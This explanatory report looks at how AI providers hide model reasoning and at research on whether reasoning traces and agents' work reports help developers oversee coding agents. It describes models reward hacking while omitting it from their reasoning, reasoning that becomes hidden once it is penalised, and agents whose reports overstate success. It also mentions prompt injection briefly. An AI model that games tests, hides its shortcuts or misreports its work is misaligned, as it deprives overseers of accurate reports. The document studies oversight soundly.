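No setting returns the raw reasoning of Anthropic's models, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers. On its current models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the reasoning field is empty unless the programmer requests a summary. The programmer's software also receives an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which it cannot read but must send back with the next message. Anthropic charges customers for all of the reasoning, even if they see none of it.

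Anthropic now shows less of its models' reasoning than it used to. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) explains that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and the Claude 4 models returned summaries. Summaries were still the default for Claude Opus 4.6, but from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards the default has been to return no reasoning text.

A newer option, still in beta, returns short progress updates that some models write between tool calls. In Anthropic's example, the model finds that some code never refreshes an expired login token, and its update ends "Editing auth.py to add the refresh call." A developer can check that kind of statement against the file.

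Reasoning is on by default in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and developers cannot turn it off on the newest models, according to the company's *Settings reference*. That setting controls whether the model reasons, not whether developers see the text. Claude Code collapses the reasoning to a single line that developers can expand, according to *Always Show Thinking*, the page for an unofficial patch that keeps it open. Recent versions don't request a summary of the reasoning unless developers change another setting.

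| Layer | What writes it | What Anthropic shows by default |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning | The model | Nothing, under any setting |
| Reasoning summary | A second model | Nothing on current models, but available on request |
| Running commentary | The model, between actions | Ordinary messages; separate progress updates only on request |
| Action trace | The software around the model | A shortened version in Claude Code, with more detail on request |
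| Work report | The model | The full text |

Other large providers have made similar choices. OpenAI withheld the raw reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024 and showed a summary instead. Google switched its Gemini models from raw text to summaries in 2025. Agents that run in the cloud often show even less while they work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) note in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that these agents return a report or a pull request (a proposed change for someone to review) rather than a live trace.

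Open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, are the exception, because anyone who runs one on their own computers receives every token it writes, including its reasoning. A coding tool built on such a model may still hide the reasoning from its users.

Records of real work contain very little reasoning. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. Only 11.5% of the sessions contained any reasoning text, and the median passage was 40 characters long, or about seven words. Most users of commercial agents therefore never see a 12,000-word trace that a developer might struggle to read.

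### Why providers withhold raw reasoning

By default, Anthropic returns no summary of the reasoning, so that the answer starts to arrive sooner. When it does offer a summary, it does so in place of the raw text for the sake of "preventing misuse", which it does not explain. OpenAI gave more specific reasons for hiding the raw reasoning when it launched o1. It cited competitive advantage, user experience and its wish to monitor reasoning it had not trained to look acceptable.

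The commercial argument for hiding reasoning is that a competitor could train its own model on it. A model trained on reasoning as well as answers can learn the steps that lead to an answer, including how to notice a mistake and start again. DeepSeek did this in 2025, training smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model, which made them much better at mathematics and programming. Anthropic's newest models may also refuse to write out their internal reasoning in an answer. The company labels these refusals "reasoning_extraction", which suggests that copying is at least part of the misuse it is concerned about.

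Raw reasoning can also contain unsafe text. A model might work through how to make a poison before deciding not to answer, and anyone who could read the reasoning would have the instructions. The company could train the model not to write such things in its reasoning, but that training would shape the text the company relies on to find out what the model is doing.

For oversight, the most important argument for keeping the reasoning private is that showing it to customers gives the company a motive to make it polite, confident and free of embarrassing remarks. Training a model to write that way could remove the passages that reveal a problem.

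These arguments support different policies. The risk of copying is a reason to restrict access to large amounts of raw text, but a short summary gives a competitor much less to learn from. A company could prevent pressure on the reasoning without hiding any of it, by keeping customers' reactions out of training. But it might reasonably doubt that it would stick to that rule once customers complained about what they had read.

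### Why developers want to see it

In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output*, an online discussion among programmers, one commenter objects to paying for tokens that customers aren't allowed to read. Others point out that they can't tell when they are paying for an agent to repeat itself without making progress. They also worry about prompt injection, in which an instruction hidden in a web page or file gives the agent a new goal. A summary might leave out a change of goal that the raw reasoning could show.

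The developers' best argument is that they are responsible for the code. If an agent misunderstands how a shop numbers its orders, someone who sees the misunderstanding in the first minute can correct it before the agent builds on it. A summary delays or weakens that check, because a second model decides what to include and can add its own mistakes. If the reasoning is hidden, it also means only the provider can investigate why an agent did something harmful.

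It is hard to tell how many developers feel this way. The request to show reasoning in Claude Code had 195 reactions when the patch's author wrote about it, and people who comment on such requests are likely to care more than most. Their argument also assumes that the reasoning is a good guide to what the agent is doing, which researchers can test.

### Testing whether reasoning is faithful

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question. Suppose a model picks B on a multiple-choice question. The researchers ask again with a hint, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C. If the model now picks C, the hint probably caused the change, so a faithful trace should mention it. The researchers then calculate how often the trace cites the hint as a reason for the answer, counting only the cases in which the answer switched to match the hint.

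Researchers at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. The researchers also trained models in six settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

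Newer models have replaced both of these, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The test may also exaggerate the problem, because a model can follow a hint like "the answer is C" without working anything out, and so doesn't need to write about it. In 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used hints that took several steps to exploit and found that the models nearly always wrote about them. A coding agent is therefore more likely to reveal a complicated plan than an easy shortcut.

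Reasoning traces can be useful evidence even when they are incomplete. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to read a stronger language model's reasoning on coding tasks and look for cheating. This worked far better than a monitor that saw only the stronger model's actions and outputs. GPT-4o isn't limited by fatigue or time, so the result doesn't show that a busy developer would do as well.

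Even a perfectly faithful trace would not reveal some errors. If the agent fixing the double charges never thinks about refunds, its trace will not mention them and will still be accurate. Planted cues test whether a model reports what influenced it, but many silent defects come from things that should have influenced it and didn't.

### What happened when Google penalised written reasoning

The OpenAI researchers also tried rewarding agents for reasoning in which the monitor found no cheating. A little of this training improved the agents' behaviour, but with more of it they kept cheating and stopped mentioning it in their reasoning.

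Google later ran into the same problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means earning the reward without doing the task properly, for example by making the code return the answer the test expects.

The detailed figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, words related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

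If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of the run, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled. Someone who searched the reasoning could have found at most 89% of the shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end. Judging by the reasoning alone, they would have thought the model was improving, because the number of shortcuts they could find would have fallen from 89 to 80.

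In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, words about shortcuts stayed about as common throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not produce a released model, so the figures do not describe Gemini 4 Argon itself. Google uses the incident to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Reasoning can also become misleading when training doesn't directly penalise discussion of shortcuts. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, openly available models learned to cheat on programming tests. When the researchers added a standard penalty for drifting from the original model's way of writing, the models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described solving the problem properly. The original model presumably wrote about honest solutions much more often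 than about cheating, so the penalty discouraged the models from discussing cheating openly.

### What if companies trained on developers' reactions?

Coding tools can record when a developer rejects a change, interrupts the agent or clicks a thumbs-down button. A tool's maker might show developers the agent's reasoning and use these reactions to train the next model. If the reasoning includes the remark "I haven't checked refunds," developers who read it are more likely to reject the change, as good oversight requires. But training on those rejections would discourage the remark, and the next model might learn either to check refunds or to omit the remark without checking.

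This could happen even if developers rate only the code. If reading the reasoning affects their ratings, training on those ratings can also shape the reasoning. Google's penalty targeted real shortcuts, but developers may also react badly to reasoning that is clumsy, long-winded or merely uncertain, so training on their reactions could remove useful warnings even faster.

Showing a summary would reduce this pressure but not remove it. Anthropic's reasoning model never receives the summary. But if a worrying passage appears in the summary and leads a developer to reject the change, training the reasoning model on that rejection still penalises the passage. To display reasoning without changing it, a company would have to exclude developers' reactions in sessions where it was shown from the reasoning model's training.

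No experiment has yet shown that real developers' reactions have this effect. The prediction is based on the OpenAI and Google results, in which the pressure came from automated scoring.

### How plans and reports compare with the log

Most developers see an agent's plans and its work report, even if they never see its reasoning. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared both with the record of the agent's actions. The sessions they studied come from SWE-chat, a public collection covering 205 software projects and 355,942 tool calls. Claude Code accounts for 83% of the sessions.

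Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich took the agents' plans from task lists and from remarks such as "I'll read the config, then update the handler." They used each agent's last message as its work report. They sorted planned steps, logged actions and reported actions into the same six types, such as reading, writing and executing, to compare the sequences.

The reports referred to only 9.4% of the actions in the log. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. Leaving out most actions is not alarming in itself, because a report should be shorter than the log, but it makes the report a poor way to find out how an agent worked. When a language model was used to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, its average score was 0.20, where 1 is a perfect match.

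An incomplete report was also not a sign that something had gone wrong. In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, the reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the agent's actions than in other sessions.

The agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps in their plans. Departing from the plan made no difference to whether the developer later changed the agent's code, so it seems to be a normal part of the work. For example, an agent should change its plan if it finds the bug in an unexpected file.

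The more interesting result is about what the reports contained when that happened. The researchers measured how far the work departed from the plan as

divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / length of plan

where LCS is the length of the longest sequence of action types that appears in both, in the same order but not necessarily without gaps. They then asked whether the report was closer to the plan or to the log:

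repair = LCS(report, plan) / length of report − LCS(report, log) / length of report

A positive repair value means that the report matches the plan better than it matches what the agent did. For example, an agent might plan to read the payment code, edit it and run the tests, but then read the code twice, edit it and never run the tests. Two of the three planned steps appear in the log, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The agent then reports, "Fixed the double charge; all tests pass." Both claims match the plan, but only the first matches the log, so repair is 1 − 1/2, or 0.5.

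In the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median value of repair was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But repair rose with divergence (correlation 0.55). Reports were closer to the log when agents had followed their plans exactly, and tended to be closer to the plan when agents had departed furthest from it. Reports may therefore be least reliable about the process when agents have departed most from their plans.

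The correlation may partly come from how the measures are defined. Both measures use the log, so a log that lacks a common type of action tends to raise divergence and repair together. Adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed the result, but that doesn't rule the problem out. The measures also ignore almost all detail, since editing the right file or the wrong one counts as the same type of action.

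Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how often the reports were false, using a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim. They checked 99 of its judgements by hand and found it much too lenient, since it had accepted 67% of the claims and the human coder only 36%. They therefore drew no conclusions from its judgements. Some of the claims they checked were plainly unsupported, such as one agent's report that "All tests pass" when it had searched through the test files but run none of the tests.

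### How often work reports contain false claims

Yang and colleagues give a better estimate of how often reports are wrong. One author compared 435 randomly sampled reports with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the results. Their findings are not fully independent of the comparison between plans and logs, because both used SWE-chat.

The researchers counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went further than the records justified. They didn't count a claim as unfaithful merely because it was untested. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 57 (13%) contained three or more. The researchers' later tests on most of these reports covered 2,356 claims, and the published error rates imply that about one in five of those claims was unfaithful. The share of reports with an unfaithful claim is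 higher because a typical report makes several claims.

Yang and colleagues used a different sample to find out what kinds of mistakes agents make. They took 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user's challenge and sorted them into four categories.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong branch |
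| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 unfinished tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent presented a guess about why audio was silent as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy", but the health check was for an older version |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. The table covers only mistakes that users noticed, so subtle mistakes are probably more common than it suggests.

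The agents in these cases had usually done real work. The agent that used the wrong branch had merged the changes and passed 225 tests before reporting "Done". Another agent raised a search's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. But the search page still requested 100 results, so the new default had no effect. The diff showed the change exactly as the agent had described it, and only someone who traced the request from the page to the server would have seen that the agent was wrong.

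Another 56 claims treated a limited check as proof of something broader. In one session, an agent used a stand-in for the real program to test whether a plugin would start. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent reported that the plugin should start normally. It hung when the user tried it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent should have named the stand-in in its report and listed startup in the real program as untested.

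Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The median time was only 5.6 minutes, as a few very long cases raised the average. These figures leave out the time people spent reading and thinking between messages, and they don't measure the effects of false claims that nobody challenged.

Developers can detect many of these errors from records they already have. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to build a checker that compares each claim in a report with the conversation and the action trace. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When simply asked to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The human annotations may miss some of the same unfaithful claims as the checker,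 so its true performance could be worse.

The 37% figure comes from developers who agreed to publish their sessions and who worked on public projects with a range of models. A company that uses a newer agent on private code could see a different rate. The figure also doesn't measure whether reasoning traces are faithful. An agent could reason accurately about a failed test and then leave the failure out of its report, or write a true report after misleading reasoning.

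### How this differs from older automation

The researchers designed the reasons displayed in the vehicle and convoy experiments, so participants didn't have to wonder whether the program had really used them.

A developer can catch an error by reading a model's reasoning only if the error appears there and the developer notices it. The older experiments held the first condition nearly constant and measured the second. They can therefore show how people use an accurate rationale, but not how much protection people get from one that may be incomplete or false.

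The action trace is closest to the older displays, because no language model writes it. For the double-charge fix, it can show whether the payment tests ran after the last edit and whether they passed, but not why the agent assumed that order numbers were unique. For that, the developer has only the model's own account and the code that creates the numbers.

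## Does reading a language model's reasoning help people catch its errors?

Since 2025, several research groups have tested how people use a language model's reasoning. Most participants were crowd workers or students, and most tasks were exam questions, puzzles or fact-checking. A few experiments involved programmers or doctors.

### Earlier experiments on AI advice

Researchers already had reason to doubt that explanations would help. In 2021, Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explaining an AI's recommendation could make people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. The same year, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested *cognitive forcing*, which makes people commit to their own view before seeing the AI's. People then accepted fewer wrong recommendations, but their decisions took more effort. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites both results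 as background to its study of scientists who program.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They did worse in tasks that involved making decisions, as oversight does.

Trials with doctors have since shown a similar pattern. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), giving doctors GPT-4 did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient care than doctors without it, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. So people who work with an AI won't necessarily correct its mistakes. To test whether seeing the AI's reasoning helps, researchers have to compare people who see the reasoning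 with people who see only the answer.

### Answers with and without the reasoning

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) made this comparison in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited high school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek's R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

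The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One showed only the answer. The others added R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, another model's after-the-fact argument for the answer, or arguments for and against the answer. The sensitivity and bias values in the table are calculated from the published acceptance rates.

| Display | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | Sensitivity, d′ | Bias, c |
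|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 46% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 46% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Reasoning summary | 66% | 49% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 42% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are "persuasive but not informative" and make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures support a milder conclusion. With the trace, people accepted more right answers and about as many wrong ones as without it, and the bar charts had the same effect in the vehicle task. Half of the answers were wrong, so if both kinds of mistake were equally serious, people would have done best with no bias towards accepting or rejecting, and the trace moved them further from that. Each correct rejection rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so differences of a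 few points could be chance.

The trace seems to have helped only people who didn't already know the answer. Participants who said they might solve a problem with more time judged 62% of answers correctly with the trace and 47% without it. For those who said they could not solve it, the figures were 59% and 47%. Those who said they immediately knew the answer did worse with the trace, at 64% compared with 80% without it. This pattern resembles the expertise reversal effect, but the participants rated their own knowledge, and some of these groups were small.

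When participants found the trace helpful, they judged 87% of answers to be right, and their judgements were correct 56% of the time. When they found it unhelpful, they judged 36% to be right and were correct 67% of the time. Most of the answers with traces they found unhelpful were wrong, so a reader who can't follow the reasoning may have good reason to doubt the answer.

*Explaining Too Much?*, another experiment, found that summaries raised trust but didn't change performance, while people performed worse with long traces from an open-weight model than with the answer alone. With every display, people overestimated how well they had done. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who tried to diagnose errors in long traces described them as repetitive and poorly organised, and had trouble following the model when it went back and corrected itself.

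An explanation can also increase confidence without improving decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people solved visual puzzles in stages. When they saw an AI's answer, their accuracy rose but their confidence did not. When they then saw its explanation, they became more confident but no more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that a new interface for checking an agent's work raised users' confidence most when they had wrongly accepted an output.

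Reading a model's reasoning may make people less likely to use what they know and the model doesn't. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports this effect in an experiment with 752 people who screened job applicants. Similarly, a developer who remembers that order numbers restart every January might read a fluent argument that they are unique and not notice the contradiction.

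In at least one study, *LLM4Trust* (2026), explanations from a language model improved the accuracy of 20 volunteers by 29%. But this gain is evidence about oversight only if some of the explanations were wrong.

### Which flaws do readers notice?

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted flaws in a model's reasoning to see which ones people noticed. They chose 400 social situations, each with a picture and a short text, from a collection that labels the behaviour in each as acceptable or unacceptable. A model wrote a step-by-step moral judgement of each situation. After another model and two human annotators confirmed that the reasoning was sound, the researchers edited some of it by removing a necessary step, inserting a contradiction, or adding a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the text.

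They also varied the final verdict and the tone. The verdict matched the collection's label half of the time. The hedged version used words such as "might" and "perhaps", the neutral one used "likely", and the confident one used "definitely" and "without doubt".

Each of the 800 crowd workers saw a single case and said whether the reasoning contained an error. They then rated, from one to seven, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

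| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 16% | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Missing step | 39% | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 3.4 | 2.2 |

People noticed about two thirds of the contradictions and invented details, but fewer than half of the missing steps. A contradiction is visible on the page, but a reader has to know what belongs in the argument to notice a missing step. Some readers may also have thought the missing step was too obvious to mention. Missing steps were the most common flaw in unedited reasoning from six models, so readers may encounter them more often than the errors they notice more easily.

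When people missed a flaw, they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system almost as much as people who had seen sound reasoning, but average trust fell to 2.0 when they noticed one. Agreement and trust were closely correlated (0.82), and people who agreed more were somewhat less likely to report an error. Noticing an error could equally have made people disagree, so this doesn't show that agreeing made them careless.

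The confident tone reduced the share of people who reported an error to 41%, compared with 47% for the neutral tone and 50% for the hedged one. It had no clear effect on agreement or trust. Park and colleagues conclude that confidence reduces scrutiny. But these three figures average 46%, well below the average of 58% who reported an error when the reasoning was flawed, so they apparently include people who saw sound reasoning. A confident tone may have made people less willing to report errors whether or not the reasoning was flawed, rather than worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound.

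Everyone in this experiment saw some reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether people would judge better without any. Moral questions are also an extreme case, since a reader often has no way to prove a verdict wrong.

People found planted errors much more easily in short solutions to problems with definite answers. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people recruited from university classes looked for mistakes in solutions averaging about four steps. With plain step-by-step reasoning, they identified the faulty step 95% of the time and reported an error in 8% of solutions without errors. When the solution began with an explicit plan, those figures were 57% and 19%, although slightly more people preferred that format.

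The 95% figure is probably too high. Each participant saw the same problem in six formats, some with errors and some without, so they could find a mistake by comparing solutions. A developer normally has one trace, and it is far longer than four steps.

### Can questions make people think harder?

If people read reasoning too passively, designers could make them do more of the thinking. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six ways of doing this. Its 108 participants, 18 for each design, answered 20 questions about choosing meals for someone with diabetes. They answered each question alone, saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer, then saw one kind of support and could change it again. The six kinds included a written explanation, the AI's confidence and questions that prompted participants to examine the suggestion.

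People often gave up a right answer when the AI suggested a wrong one. Of the 203 correct answers participants gave before seeing a wrong suggestion, they changed 94 to wrong ones.

The researchers then measured whether the added support made people follow right suggestions more often and wrong ones less often. Written explanations made little difference, but the questions and showing the AI's confidence each produced a significant improvement. Questions may help because a person has to look at the evidence to answer them. One participant noticed that the AI had identified pizza on a plate that had none.

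The evidence for questions is weaker than this suggests. Questions did not significantly improve the accuracy of people's final answers, and according to a later passage in the paper, they made reliance worse. Every participant also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which is a form of cognitive forcing, so the results don't establish how well questions work for people who see the AI's answer first, as developers usually do.

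Friction can also make people reject good advice. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which several measures made people rely less on wrong advice but did not better match their reliance to the quality of the advice. Before showing developers the agent's report, a coding tool could ask them how a customer might still be charged twice. No one has yet tested whether this would catch more errors or only slow down every review.

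### Is code easier to check?

Defenders of displayed reasoning could argue that these experiments were unfair tests. Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who could not verify the answers, and there was no agreed way to verify the moral judgements. Reasoning should help more when it leads readers to something they can check, as the highlighted maze routes did. Developers can make such checks by running code, searching it and writing new tests.

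But giving people something to check doesn't always change what they accept. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 crowd workers checked facts with an AI's help and rated the source documents the most useful information, whether or not they saw an explanation. Those who said they relied heavily on the AI tended to use its explanations, while more sceptical people tended to use the documents. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that linked each claim in an AI's answer to its evidence. People who used it trusted the AI less but did not rely on it significantly less.

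The best evidence about programmers comes from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026). An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a program's result and raises an error if it isn't. The researchers showed 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, short functions with assertions written by a language model, and asked them to judge whether each assertion was correct. Some assertions came with an English comment, which could be accurate, incomplete, too strict or wrong.

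The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and rejected 49% of the wrong ones, and were about equally confident in both. Even accurate comments did not improve their accuracy, although they spent about 20 seconds longer on assertions with accurate comments than on those with none. They were less accurate with incomplete comments than with accurate ones, and more confident with incomplete comments than with none. The researchers found no sign that experience made programmers more accurate.

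One function returned the items that two lists have in common, without repeats. The incorrect assertion about this function failed when the first list contained a repeated item. Only 10% of participants caught this by reading. Running the code on the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] would have revealed the error, but participants would first have had to think of testing a list with a repeat.

Ten other programmers talked through their reasoning aloud. In 18 of the 29 cases where they concluded that an assertion was wrong, they had worked through an example that made it fail. But in 14 of those 18, they already suspected a problem and used the example to confirm it.

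The problem therefore still partly applies to code. Code is easy to run, but someone has to suspect a fault and choose an input that exposes it. For the double-charge fix, the useful test would use two orders from different years with the same number. A developer who reads a confident statement in the trace that order numbers are unique has no reason to write that test.

People may also postpone the most useful check. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* describes 22 professional analysts checking an AI's analyses. They started with what the tool had done, and didn't ask whether the result made sense unless something looked wrong. A tidy account of the procedure could keep a reviewer from getting to that question.

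These comments described single assertions, so they were much narrower than an agent's reasoning. Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to ordinary code review in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*. Their 34 participants decided whether to accept real code changes after an AI had recommended accepting or rejecting each one. Participants trusted the AI most when it gave review comments and explained them beside the relevant lines, but they agreed with it most often, 89% of the time, when it gave the comments alone.

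The researchers suggest that the fuller explanations prompted people to question the AI more. But the rate of agreement can't show whether people rejected more of its bad recommendations or more of its good ones.

### Arguments for an answer and critiques of it

Most explanations give reasons for an answer, whereas a critique describes a way the answer might be wrong, such as "two orders from different years could have the same number". A reasoning trace may contain both, since it can include an objection that is later dismissed, but its conclusion normally supports the answer. A critique is useful to a developer if it suggests a test they had not thought of.

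In the exam experiment, people rejected wrong answers most often when they saw arguments for and against the answer, 53% of the time compared with 46% when they saw the answer alone. They also accepted more right answers than they did without an explanation. They could tell right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw the full trace, but they did not become more inclined to accept answers regardless of whether they were right. The improvement in rejecting wrong answers is small enough to be chance, and the experiment didn't test a critique alone because the display always included an argument in favour.

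In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) recruited medical doctors online, 20 for each version of the experiment, and gave each doctor 30 cases to diagnose. For each case, the doctors made a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's diagnosis and confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI.

Doctors who had disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis switched to it 26% of the time when their trust was high and 8% of the time when it was lower. When they had disagreed with a correct AI diagnosis, they rejected it 68% of the time if their trust was low and 40% of the time otherwise.

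The researchers then showed people reasons against the AI's advice when their trust was high and reasons for it when their trust was low. Across experiments with doctors and lay people, this reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses also reduced reliance on wrong advice, but did not stop people from rejecting correct advice. The method is hard to copy in a coding tool because it relied on people rating their trust after every case, and the researchers could not predict trust accurately from behaviour alone.

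Park and colleagues planted flaws in reasoning and asked models to find them. Like people, the models were worst at noticing missing steps, and their results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. They found 31% of missing steps when asked a general question and 79% when the prompt listed the types of error, and they wrongly flagged 20% of sound reasoning in both cases. When asked specifically about missing steps, they found 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning.

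If a critic performed equally well on code, and 20 of 100 changes contained this kind of error, the results would be as follows.

| Prompt | Errors flagged (of 20) | Sound changes flagged (of 80) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question | 6 | 16 | 27% |
| List of error types | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| Missing steps only | 18 | 40 | 31% |

The narrowest prompt flags two more errors than the list of error types, but it creates 26 more flags to investigate, which would take 104 minutes at four minutes each. If the developer confirms half of the genuine errors, the extra work prevents one error on average. That would be worthwhile for a payment error that takes ten hours to fix, but not for an error that takes one hour.

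## How do skilled developers oversee coding agents, and what do they miss?

In most experiments on language models' reasoning, researchers give people an answer to judge. Developers at work must also decide what to look at and how long to spend on it. Interviews, surveys and usage data from 2025 and 2026 suggest that they focus on the plan and the finished code, and that few read an agent's reasoning closely while it works.

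### Before, during and after the agent's work

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and all used agents at work at least once a week. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

These developers began overseeing the agent before they gave it a task. They wrote standing instructions about the project and listed things the agent must never delete, although some kept the default settings. They then planned the work with the agent, splitting large tasks into pieces they could test separately, questioning its proposed design, and sometimes writing the most important lines themselves. One developer learned not to leave an agent unattended when it forgot an important technical decision and made a different one hours later.

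Hardly any developers watched the agent work. Most never chose to look at its reasoning, and the others skimmed it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took unusually long. One developer said the agent always sounded confident, but estimated that its explanations of its own actions were wrong 10% of the time. Correcting an agent halfway through was unreliable, so some developers preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

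The researchers suspect that people rarely watched because they had given the agents small, quick tasks. Watching may be more useful to developers who now leave agents running for hours, but they may also have far more to read.

Developers did most of their checking after the agent had finished, by reading the diff and running tests. One approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Another let agents "run wild" on prototypes. Developers found it slow to review code they hadn't written, and they had to review it again after every correction, since the agent might have changed something else.

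In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. They identified seven stages of supervision, with waiting for the agent and monitoring it as separate stages. In online discussions, they also found that developers concentrated their effort on planning, handed some of the supervision to other agents, and turned repeated corrections into standing instructions.

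*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents, 20 of whom had at least eight years' programming experience. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Yet 11 preferred the agent to check in with them only at important milestones, and another two only when something risky or unexpected happened. These preferences don't show whether checking at milestones would catch such bugs.

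### Four rules of thumb

The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed used four rules of thumb to make reviews manageable. The table shows how each rule could fail on the double-charge fix.

| Rule of thumb | What the developer does | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A good plan means good work | Reviews the plan closely and the code lightly | The agent plans to run the payment tests but never does |
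| Passing tests mean correct code | Reads the test results | No test includes a refund |
| A quick look will reveal problems | Skims the reasoning, the summary and the names of functions | The code looks tidy but assumes that order numbers never repeat |
| The agent knows unfamiliar technology better | Accepts how it uses a library | The library handles repeated requests in a way the developer doesn't know about |

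The first rule is risky because agents often depart from their plans, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found. A developer who has read only the plan doesn't know what the agent did.

The third rule shows how some skilled developers use displayed reasoning. One described glancing at an agent's reasoning and changes, then concluding that "it did the right thing based on what it said". This check can reveal changes that differ from what the agent described, but it can't reveal a wrong premise, because code written on the false premise that order numbers are unique will still match the reasoning.

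Under the fourth rule, one developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had read every line and said they "looked legit". Another gave the same task to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

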